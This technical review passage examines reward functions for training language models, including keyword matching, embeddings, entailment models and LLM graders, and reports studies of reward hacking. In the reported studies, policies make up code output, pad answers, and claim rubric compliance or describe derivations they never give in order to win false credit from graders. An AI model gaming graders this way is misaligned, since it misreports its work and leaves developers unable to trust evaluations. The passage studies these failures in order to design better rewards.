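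Xu and colleagues sorted the causes into seven classes with 31 subcategories. The most common was a difference in language, especially when the response or the reference contained words as well as symbols. Differences in formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as when one answer gave a range as an interval and the other gave it as an inequality.

### Lists of equivalent forms

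A developer can make keyword matching more tolerant by giving each keyword a list of equivalent forms. With *F_k* as the list for keyword *k*, direct matching becomes

$$r_{\text{forms}} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\mathbf{1}[\text{some } f \in F_k \text{ appears in } y]$$

For the seasons question, the synonyms for *tilted* might include "tilt", "leans" and "inclined". *Steeper angle* might have "more directly", *longer days* might have "more hours of light", and *distance* might have "near". The paraphrase then matches four of the five keywords and scores 0.8 instead of 0. It misses *axis* because "leans to one side" expresses the whole key point about the tilt without a separate word for the axis. Adding synonyms can't fix that, because the mistake is using two keywords for one idea.

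Lists of equivalent forms also handle mixed wording, where an answer uses one reference's form of one keyword and another reference's form of the next. They can work with ordered matching if the program replaces each form with a common label before comparing the sequences. Keyword order would still matter, so the reordered answer would stay at 0.67.

Each new form gives wrong answers another way to get credit. Once "near" counts as *distance*, "Summer comes when the Earth is near the Sun" earns a third of the ordered reward instead of nothing. The results from mathematics also suggest that the lists would never be complete. Mathematics has exact definitions, and programmers have been adding equivalence rules to its verifiers for years, but the verifiers still reject correct answers. A language model could easily write long lists when it extracts the keywords, but somebody would have to check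 that they are neither too short nor too loose.

### Does rejecting correct answers harm training?

A policy might still learn well from a reward that misses some correct answers, as long as enough of the others get credit. Xu and colleagues examined this by training two 7B models with GRPO on 5,000 difficult mathematics problems and rechecking every rollout afterward. On average, the verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of the rollouts at each step. By the end of training, it had wrongly rejected at least one rollout for about half of the problems.

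These errors had the greatest effect early on. At one stage, the verifier rejected every rollout for 50% of the problems, while the language models rejected every rollout for only 35%. So for 15% of the problems, at least one rollout was correct but all eight received a reward of 0, and GRPO learned nothing from them. The same loss of signal occurs when no rollout contains a keyword. Gupta and Joshi also report a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on rollouts for the same prompt, although some of that may reflect how hard the prompts are. A reference in an unusual form will probably cause the verifier to reject most of the correct answers in the group.

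To measure how much wrongly rejected answers hurt training, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to recheck rejected answers and restored the reward to those it considered correct. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with and without this correction.

| Test | Verifier alone | With rechecking |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% |
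| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% |

Almost all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. The average on the other three tests rose by only 0.2 points. However, the researchers scored those three with the verifier that caused the problem, so a model that had learned to give correct answers in more forms would have got less credit for it. The training questions also came from a pool known to cause false negatives, which probably made the gain larger than it would be on typical questions.

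Huang and colleagues also had a language model recheck rejected answers, and the average across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. With training on the broader science dataset, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 41.4% to 45.0%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a similar "appeals" step for answers that fail an exact match. The evidence from mathematics is fairly consistent that rejecting correct answers lowers scores by a few points, and by more where answers vary more in form.

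A policy can partly compensate for false negatives by changing how it writes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always compute the right answer. They made the checker reject correct answers that used a common way of setting formulas on their own line. The policy first stopped using that format and then learned the arithmetic, so it learned later than with a correct checker but reached a similar final accuracy.

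This may not apply to keywords, for two reasons. First, the policy could easily switch away from the rejected format, whereas a policy that never says "steeper angle" may not find the accepted phrase. Second, the checker gave wrong answers no reward, so a rejected correct answer scored no lower than a wrong one. Under keyword matching, a wrong answer can score higher than a correct paraphrase, as in the seasons example.

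Egashira and colleagues also tested checkers that accepted any answer containing a particular word, and these did much more damage. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write what looked like Python code and then made up the output. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained with a correct checker. When the word was "Certainly", the policy mostly put it at the start of sound arithmetic, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. A coverage reward normally looks for several words and gives partial credit for each, so the effect should be weaker. But these results suggest that giving credit for keywords in wrong answers is a bigger threat than denying credit for paraphrases.

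### Does training narrow the policy's wording?

Egashira and colleagues' policy stopped using a valid format because the checker rejected it. A keyword reward should similarly make a policy use *tilted* more often and "leans to one side" less often. That may be harmless, or even desirable where a field has a standard term, but it would be a loss if the policy became worse at explaining things in simpler words or adapting to different readers.

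Jiang and colleagues tested whether RLVRR makes answers less varied. They sampled five answers per prompt and computed Self-BLEU, which uses BLEU to compare answers to the same prompt and is lower when they share less wording. The RLVRR-trained model scored 24.0, almost the same as the model trained with a reward model (23.9) and Qwen's own instruct model (23.7). They conclude that RLVRR does not sacrifice diversity.

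This is good evidence that the answers did not all become copies of one template, but much weaker evidence about whether the keywords varied. Self-BLEU counts sequences of up to four words across the entire answer, and keywords are only a small part of it. Five answers could all use "tilted", "axis" and "longer days" and still have a low Self-BLEU if the sentences around those words differed. A more direct test would be to count how many different expressions the policy uses for each key point before and after training.

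The comparison with imitation is also hard to interpret. On new prompts, the RLVRR-trained model's answers were slightly more similar to the references than the imitation-trained model's, as measured with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. Jiang and colleagues also found that imitation had the higher BLEU score on the training prompts but lost that lead on new ones. This fits their claim that keywords teach content without requiring the reference's exact sentences. But an answer can be closer to a reference because it covers the same points or because it uses the same terms, and embeddings reflect both.

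Chang and colleagues found little sign that creative tasks suffer most from training on fixed references. Their 7B model scored 66.7 on a set of creative tasks after training with BLEU, 67.2 after training with a reward model and 60.4 after imitation. But these scores measure the quality of individual answers, so a model could score well while writing in much the same way every time.

Chang and colleagues did find one clear case of narrower wording. After training with BLEU, the 3B model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the 7B model did so 27.1% of the time. Fewer than 1% of the references contained the phrase, so matching the references can hardly explain the habit. The 3B and 7B models trained with a reward model similarly began 70.6% and 35.2% of their answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified slight preferences the models already had. Since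 GRPO reinforces every token of a high-scoring rollout, a phrase can spread because it often appears in good answers. Some narrowing may therefore come from the training algorithm, whatever the reward. A study of keyword rewards would need a comparison run with a different reward to separate the algorithm's effect from that of the keyword reward.

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor the other researchers described above who studied keyword and word-overlap rewards reworded correct answers and scored them again, so the share of credit that a correct paraphrase loses in real training is still unmeasured. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of this kind for a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. After a policy had trained against it with GRPO, rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward, so a large part of that gain depended on phrasing.

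The same test would be easy to run on a keyword reward. A developer could take answers from before and after training, have a language model rephrase them, and ask people to confirm that every key point was still there. The drop in score when the earlier answers are rephrased would show how much the matching rule penalizes paraphrase. If the drop was much larger for the later answers, some of the apparent improvement would come from learning the reference's words.

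## Does matching by meaning solve the problem?

Matching by meaning gives correct paraphrases more credit. How much more depends on how the program judges meaning, and every method makes mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit. The main methods, from least to most compute, are synonym classes, embeddings, entailment models and LLM graders.

Three earlier answers to the seasons question are a useful test of matching by meaning. The paraphrase is correct but uses the phrases "leans to one side" and "how near the Sun is". The bare list has all five keywords and no sentences. The false answer says that the Earth's axis is tilted but that this doesn't matter, because distance causes the seasons.

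| Method | Paraphrase | Bare list | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact keywords | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Synonym classes | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Embeddings | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold |
| Entailment model or LLM grader that makes no mistakes | 1.0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Even a grader that matched meaning perfectly would give the false answer a third of the reward, because the answer includes the first key point, that the Earth's axis is tilted. To withhold that credit, the developer would have to write the key point as "the tilt causes the seasons".

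### Synonym classes

A synonym class is a list of equivalent forms that the program treats as one word. The program ignores grammar, so it counts "not angry" as *angry* and gives full marks to a bare list of keywords.

*AffectGPT-RL* uses synonym classes to train a model that watches a video and lists the emotions a person shows. The classes are built in three steps. First, a language model generates other forms of each emotion word, so that *happier* and *happiness* count as *happy*. It then generates synonyms, so that *joyful* does too. Finally, the program groups each fine emotion under a broad one using an emotion wheel, a chart with broad emotions at the center and finer ones around them. There is no agreed wheel, so the program scores with five wheels separately and averages the results.

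For each wheel, the score combines precision and recall. If the prediction covers *n* groups, the reference covers *m*, and they share *c*, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{n + m}$$

A wrong guess makes *n* larger and lowers the score, but this discourages long lists only weakly. The program removes duplicates after grouping, so a second word from the same group doesn't lower the score on that wheel, and it may match something on another wheel that groups emotions differently. A guess at a new group raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current *F*₁, so the threshold is lower for worse answers. Suppose the reference has two groups and the model has named only one of them, for a score of 0.67. Another guess then raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than one in three.

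The policy learned to write long lists with many redundant emotion words. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same project, had also removed GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model because the penalty held back performance. That penalty might have limited such lists.

To fix this, the developers multiplied the reward by a length penalty whenever the prediction had more emotion words (*n*) than the reference (*m*). They tried three versions of the penalty. The third column of the table shows the multiplier for a prediction of six emotion words when the reference has three.

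| Penalty | Formula | Multiplier | Score, one run | Score, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 68.39 | not reported |
| Strictest | 1 ÷ (*n* − *m* + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 | 67.74 |
| Middle | *m* ÷ *n* | 0.50 | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| Loosest | log *m* ÷ log *n* | 0.61 | 68.05 | 68.00 |

All three stopped the overlong answers and lowered scores by less than a point. The developers recommend the two looser ones, because the strictest also led to what they call reward degradation. But the logarithmic version is strict when the reference has only one emotion, because log *m* is then 0 and naming a second emotion removes the whole reward.

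The benchmark uses the same synonym-based score as the reward, so padding may have inflated the unpenalized result. Padding can't explain most of the improvement, because supervised training on the same data reached only 62.84. But on four tests of positive or negative sentiment, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 1.3 points lower on average than its predecessor. The developers think this is partly because it names subtle emotions when "positive" or "negative" would be enough.

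### Embeddings and relevance scores

Developers train embedding models to give texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, or vectors, so nobody has to write down synonyms. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. One way to build a coverage reward from it is to compare every sentence *s* in the rollout with every key point *p_m*, and count the key point as present if the closest sentence reaches a threshold *τ*:

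$$r_{\text{emb}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{s \in y}\ \cos\left(e(s),\, e(p_m)\right) \ge \tau\right]$$

Here *e* is the embedding model. "Our planet leans to one side" shares no important words with "Earth's axis is tilted", but *e* should still give them fairly similar vectors.

Negation is harder, because cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are and not whether they agree. The third key point is "Distance to the Sun is not the cause". The false claim "Distance to the Sun is the cause" differs from it by one word, while the correct paraphrase "How near the Sun is makes no difference" is worded differently. A threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the false claim only if the paraphrase is scored as more similar to the key point, which the training of embedding models doesn't guarantee. A bare list of keywords is on the right subject, so a threshold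 low enough to accept loose paraphrases may accept it too.

This argument is inferred from how embeddings work, not measured. Chang and colleagues' comparison of BERTScore with BLEU can't confirm or refute it, because none of the answers came from a policy trained to score well on either measure.

*CoRe*, the system for rewriting video search queries, is an example of what can happen when a policy does train against a learned measure of similarity. Its relevance model gives each pair of query and video a score from 0 to 1, which combines a score based on text with one that also draws on other content in the video. The reward compares averages of these scores:

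$$r_{\text{base}} = \frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{\,1+\gamma}}{S_{\text{neg}}} \cdot \left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

*S*_pos is the average for videos that users tended to click, *S*_neg is the average for videos they saw but ignored, and *S*_rand is the average for five random videos. The program also limits the result to a fixed range. The exponent *γ* gives slightly more weight to the clicked videos, so a rewrite can score higher without better separating good videos from bad ones. If it raises all three averages by 10%, the second factor stays the same, but the first grows by a factor of 1.1 to the power *γ*.

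Suppose someone who has just watched a video about the Earth's orbit searches for "seasons". A good rewrite might be "why the Earth has seasons". The policy tends to add clauses for several possible meanings, so it would produce something more like "why the Earth has seasons, summer and winter weather, seasonal daylight". A measure of relatedness is unlikely to penalize these additions, because each is related to the topic.

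The developers retrain the model every week, and an automatic check compares each new version on three measures derived from the reward and four independent of it. The independent measures are the length of the rewrites, how often the model finishes before the length limit, and two statistics on how predictable its word choices are. In the pilot, the reward measures kept improving, and only the independent ones revealed the padding. Over five months, the check approved 16 of 20 weekly versions.

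They also changed the reward itself:

$$r = r_{\text{base}} \cdot \min\left(\frac{L_{\text{target}}}{L},\, 1\right)^{\lambda} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{cut}}$$

*L* is the length of the rewrite, and "cut" is 1 if the rewrite hit the length limit and 0 otherwise. The penalty on any one rewrite is mild. With *λ* at 0.1, a rewrite of twice the target length would keep 93% of its reward. The developers argue that the effect adds up when a policy drifts toward long rewrites across all its output.

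### Entailment models

An entailment model reads a premise and a hypothesis and estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For a coverage reward, the rollout is the premise and each key point is a hypothesis. If *e_m* is 1 when the rollout implies key point *m*, and *c_m* is 1 when it contradicts it, a possible reward is

$$r_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(e_m - \lambda\, c_m\right)$$

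The weight *λ* sets the penalty for contradictions. With *λ* at 0, a scoring model that makes no mistakes gives the false answer about the seasons 0.33. With *λ* at 1, the false answer gets 0, because the penalty for attributing the seasons to distance cancels the credit for mentioning the tilt. With either value, the paraphrase gets 1.0 and the bare list gets 0, because the list makes no claim that could imply anything.

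Entailment has a direction, unlike cosine similarity. "The Earth's axis is tilted by about 23 degrees" implies that the axis is tilted, but the reverse isn't true. An answer more specific than the key point therefore passes and a vaguer one fails, which is usually what a developer wants.

Long answers are harder to check. If the program checks one sentence at a time, it can miss a key point that the answer explains over two sentences. It can also find support for a key point in one sentence and miss a later sentence that retracts it. Checking the whole answer at once avoids both problems but is harder for the model doing the checking.

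All of this assumes that the entailment model judges correctly. During training, the policy may produce sentences that the entailment model wrongly accepts, and GRPO would then reinforce them. The results for LLM graders, which make much the same judgment with far larger networks, suggest that this is a serious risk.

### LLM graders that give credit by mistake

An LLM grader can accept almost any correct paraphrase and follow instructions about what should count. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a policy is trained against such a grader. They distinguish two ways the score can mislead. The grader may give credit that the rubric doesn't justify, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

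Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each subject had two runs, one graded by GPT-4o-mini and the other by GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that costs much more to run. The graders gave a reason for their decision on each criterion and were instructed to accept a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them.

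A panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training, so a criterion that the training grader accepted and the whole panel rejected was probably a grading error. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the policy every 25 training steps and looked at criteria that the training grader accepted now but hadn't accepted at the previous check. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected:

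$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\, N\, J}{\sum w\, N}$$

The sums run over all criteria in the test set. *w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the credit is new, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the grader newly accepts 20 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 8 of them, the rate is 40%.

| Subject and grader | Criteria wrongly accepted before training | Exploitation rate during training |
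|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, most of the new credit late in training was for content that the panel couldn't find. This also happened with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the medical rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

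The policy improved at first, even by the panel's scores. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then stayed level and ended at 0.36, while the training grader's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the score also rose at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the stronger grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

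The exploitation rate covers only new credits, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the score was false. Some credits are new only by chance, because the policy writes a different answer at each check. As real progress slows, these chance credits make up a larger share of the new credits.

The panel can be wrong too. On about 3,200 judgments per subject that medical and science experts had also made, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. GPT-OSS-120B did just as well, scoring 80.2 and 80.1 in the two subjects, so when the panel rejected a credit from this stronger grader, the panel may sometimes have been wrong. GPT-4o-mini scored only about five points lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, yet training against it went much worse. As with recall in the study of written critiques, a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how well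 it would grade once a policy trained against it.

### What the graders got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, had GPT-5.4 describe each error in a sentence, and grouped the descriptions into three types:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts and the answer covers only some. For example, the grader accepts "steeper sunlight for more hours" when the answer mentions only the hours.
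- **Implied content treated as stated (34.6%).** The grader fills in a claim or a reason that the answer never gives. It might accept "the tilt explains everything" as an account of how sunlight changes.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer is on the right topic but makes a different claim. The grader might credit "distance is not the cause" because the answer discusses distance.

The first type often comes from how a criterion is written, since a criterion with only one part can't be half met. The other two come from tolerance of paraphrase. To accept "leans to one side" for a tilted axis, a grader has to infer what the writer meant, and inferring also leads it to credit things the writer never said.

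The weaker grader made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the proportions of the three error types were nearly the same for both, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this similarity reflects a basic limitation of grading with rubrics. It may also partly reflect how GPT-5.4 described the cases and how the smaller model sorted those descriptions, since the same two models handled every case.

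They also found a way to detect the problem without the panel. They put the rubric in the policy's own instructions, sampled ten answers, and measured how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

Each *ℓ* is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weaker grader, both the gap and the panel's score stopped improving midway through training, but nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop.

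The untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the medical rubric. Without the rubric, it never scored above 0.38 when checked during training with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini. The model could evidently write most of what the rubrics required, but this training taught it to do only a small part of that unprompted.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A perfect grader wouldn't have solved the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The table shows the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

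| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the rubrics mostly reward completeness. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that forbid errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of requirements that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of prohibitions they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add the same disclaimer to every answer, whatever the question.

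Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims, which seems to be mainly because they made more claims overall. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the "presence" criteria tended to have more false claims, but the number of criteria met had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false.

The comparison without a rubric wasn't entirely neutral. The judges had to rate conciseness, base the correctness rating on the number of errors rather than their frequency, and prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. Those criteria are reasonable in medicine, but they count against long answers, and a reader who wanted thorough coverage might have judged differently. Still, a full-point fall in overall quality is large, and all three judges' ratings fell.

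The conflict was milder on HealthBench, where criteria that forbid something make up 22.5% of the rubric weight, and overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. The prompts were also different, so the more balanced rubrics may not be the only reason.

A better grader reduced the loss in overall answer quality but did not prevent it. In GPT-5.4's ratings, medical answers scored 2.26 points below the untrained model's after training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and 0.95 points below after training with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

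### Claims in place of content

Unlike a keyword matcher, an LLM grader can be persuaded by an answer's claims about itself. For example, an answer to the seasons question might read: "This response explains the tilt of the axis, covers the angle of sunlight and the length of the days, and correctly rules out distance." This answer explains nothing, but a careless grader may accept it because it claims to meet every criterion.

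In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw a policy learn to do this. They compared two ways to prepare a model for training with a rubric reward. In both, a student model learned from a larger teacher, and only the teacher could see the rubric. With ordinary imitation, the teacher wrote complete answers and the student learned to reproduce them. With on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and learned, at each token, to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Both students then trained with a version of GRPO on science questions. The grader, Qwen3-32B, marked each criterion as met or not and gave no reasons.

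After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers searched the answers for phrases that mentioned the rubric or claimed the answer was correct or complete. They then had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion it accepted.

| Preparation | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
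|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The policy first trained by imitation only claimed that it had presented the derivation, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric, yet it received full marks. The other policy gave formulas and scored 0.648. If both answers had been in the same GRPO group, the update would have favored the one without a derivation.

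The fall to 0.404 is strong evidence of gaming. The flagged answers lost an average of 0.57 points, nearly all of it because of the new instructions rather than the check on the quotations. The other policy's stable score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues regraded only the flagged answers. Only 1.7% of its answers were flagged, so the average could have fallen by at most 0.017, even if all of them had dropped from full marks to zero. The result shows that the policy seldom used the flagged phrases, but not how the rest of its answers would fare under strict grading.

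A separate test partly fills this gap. GPT-4o-mini graded every answer in a held-out set under strict instructions, which included ignoring keyword stuffing. On the science questions, the student with three billion parameters scored 0.682 after imitation and reinforcement learning, and 0.735 after distillation and reinforcement learning. The student with seven billion scored 0.815 and 0.829, respectively. Distillation still scored higher, but by a much smaller margin than in the regraded scores. The two sets of scores may come from different stages of training.

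The false credit also weakened the training signal. At step 600, all eight rollouts received full marks on 41.2% of the prompts, so their rubric scores no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones.

The teacher may have started the habit. It was told to maximize the rubric score, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its answers included claims of compliance, which the student copied and reinforcement learning then amplified. In another run, they told the teacher simply to write a complete answer using the rubric. The student trained to imitate it developed a different shortcut and began to write outlines. Its answer on why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation included instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance but did neither, and it still scored 30 out of 30. A search for answers with at least five such bullet points flagged 42.6% by step 896, and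 regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Some of the flagged answers may have been legitimate advice, but such a large drop implies that many weren't.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, report similar behavior with a different type of grader, which compares two answers and decides which better meets the rubric. They tested comparison graders and used the one that best predicted human preferences as the reward in GRPO. The resulting policy claimed that its answers met the requirements, and it scored lower than before training on IFEval, which is scored by a program. A language model that only reads an answer may believe a claim about its length, but the claim doesn't affect a program's word count.

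### What the exchange is worth

Semantic matching solves much of the paraphrase problem, though perhaps less than one might expect. In Mahmoud and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected 6.8% of all the medical criteria when grading the untrained model's answers, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 3.2%. Those answers met only about 29% of the criteria by weight. If that share also holds for a simple count, GPT-4o-mini missed nearly a quarter of the criteria the answers met, and GPT-OSS-120B missed about a tenth. These errors may have little to do with wording, so the two shares are rough upper limits on how much a grader of this kind misses because of paraphrase. A keyword matcher can miss everything, as it does with the seasons paraphrase.

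The trade-off is that the grader wrongly accepts some answers, and in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments this did more damage than rejecting correct ones. When a grader accepts an empty or false answer, GRPO makes such answers more likely, so the error becomes more common during training. For example, GPT-4o-mini, grading medical answers, wrongly accepted 10.3% of criteria before training, and by the end 65% of the new credit it gave was for content that the panel rejected.

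The policy also games the two kinds of reward differently. A keyword matcher can reward an answer that flatly denies a key point or only lists keywords. An LLM grader should catch both, but it can reward half an answer, a hint, a related claim or a confident description of work that the policy hasn't done. These are harder to spot, because a developer can search for repeated keywords but has to read an answer closely to notice that it describes a derivation without giving it.

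A reward that tolerates more paraphrase doesn't necessarily produce a better model, either. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a 3B model did as well after training with keywords alone as after training with an LLM grader.

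## Which repairs work?

Coverage rewards are easy to game because they penalize extra text little or not at all. The obvious repair is to penalize text that an answer doesn't need, but a program must first identify that text, and a crude rule for doing so makes the paraphrase problem worse.

### Penalizing unlisted words

A program can estimate precision as the share of an answer's content words that also appear in the reference. The penalty on unlisted words in R3, the reward for questions about images, works on this principle. The table shows this estimate for two earlier answers to the seasons question. The reference answer is that Earth's axis is tilted, that a hemisphere gets steeper sunlight and longer days in summer, and that distance is not the cause.

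| Answer | Content words | Also in the reference | Precision by words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase ("Our planet leans to one side...") | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| False answer ("Earth's axis is tilted, but that does not matter...") | 13 | 9 | 0.69 |

The exact counts depend on what the program treats as a content word, but the ranking doesn't. When a writer replaces a reference word with a synonym, the answer loses a keyword match and gains an unlisted word, so a reward with this penalty penalizes the same substitution twice. Lists of equivalent forms would help only with the synonyms they contain. A plain length penalty, like the ones in *AffectGPT-RL*, doesn't depend on vocabulary, but it penalizes a necessary sentence as much as a useless one.

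### Sharing credit among sentences

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, judge precision by meaning. Their reward, FORK, uses an LLM grader and an ordinary weighted rubric, and it computes recall in the usual way, as the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. To compute precision, it goes through the answer sentence by sentence:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
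2. For each criterion, the grader finds every unit that helps to meet it. Those units share one credit equally.
3. The grader looks at the credits and sets a threshold for this particular answer. Units at or above the threshold count as necessary.
4. The grader separately decides whether each unit is factually correct. One false claim makes the whole unit incorrect.

If *m_ji* is 1 when unit *i* helps to meet criterion *j*, and *K_j* is the number of units that do so, then unit *i* receives the credit

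$$c_i = \sum_{j:\,K_j>0} \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}$$

Precision is the share of the *n* units that are both necessary (*N_i* = 1) and correct (*C_i* = 1):

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i\, C_i$$

The reward combines *P* with recall *R* by the *F*_β formula that Voorhees used for the TREC pilot. She set β at 5, while Ryu and colleagues use 1 or 1.25, which gives precision far more weight. With β at 1, the reward is the harmonic mean of the two:

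$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the policy answers the seasons question in three sentences, and the grader sets the threshold at 0.75.

| Unit | Key points it serves | Credit | Necessary | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our planet leans to one side, so in summer a hemisphere faces the Sun more directly for more hours." | Tilt (shared), light | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| "In other words, its axis is tilted." | Tilt (shared) | 0.5 | No | Yes |
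| "Distance is not the cause, although the Earth is nearest the Sun in July." | Distance | 1 | Yes | No |

The answer makes all three key points, so a coverage reward gives it 1.0. But the second sentence repeats the first, and the third contains an error, because the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July. Precision is therefore 1/3, and *F*₁ is 0.5. Deleting the repetition would raise the reward to 0.67, correcting the error would raise it to 0.8, and doing both would raise it to 1.0. The first sentence gets full credit even though it uses neither "axis" nor "tilted".

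FORK also changes when adding a sentence raises the expected reward. An answer of ten necessary, correct sentences that meets five of ten equally weighted criteria has an *F*₁ of 0.667. An eleventh sentence that adds nothing lowers this to 0.645, while one that correctly meets a sixth criterion raises it to 0.75. Adding the sentence therefore raises the expected reward only if its chance of success is above about one in five, whereas any chance above zero is enough under a pure coverage reward.

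Using the harmonic mean to combine precision and recall also matters. An answer consisting of one correct sentence that meets one of ten criteria has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Its score would be 0.55 with a simple average but is 0.18 with *F*₁, the harmonic mean. When Ryu and colleagues trained on the simple average, recall ended at 26.2%, compared with 32.5% for *F*₁.

### What happened in training

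Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics written by language models. GPT-5.4 then scored the trained model's answers to 1,391 test prompts and, without seeing the rubric, compared each answer with the untrained model's. The lengths below must be in characters, because the policy had a limit of 2,000 tokens.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against untrained model | Length |
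|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

OnlineRubrics adds new criteria during training by comparing the policy's answers with the untrained model's. The abstract reporting FORK's improvement uses OnlineRubrics' 10.6% as the baseline, but standard coverage training won only 3.1%.

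FORK kept about three-quarters of the recall gained by standard training and more than doubled its precision. With β at 1.25, recall was 35.8%, nearly the same as with standard training, and precision was 49.0%. Raising β to 2 lowered precision to 43.6% without improving recall.

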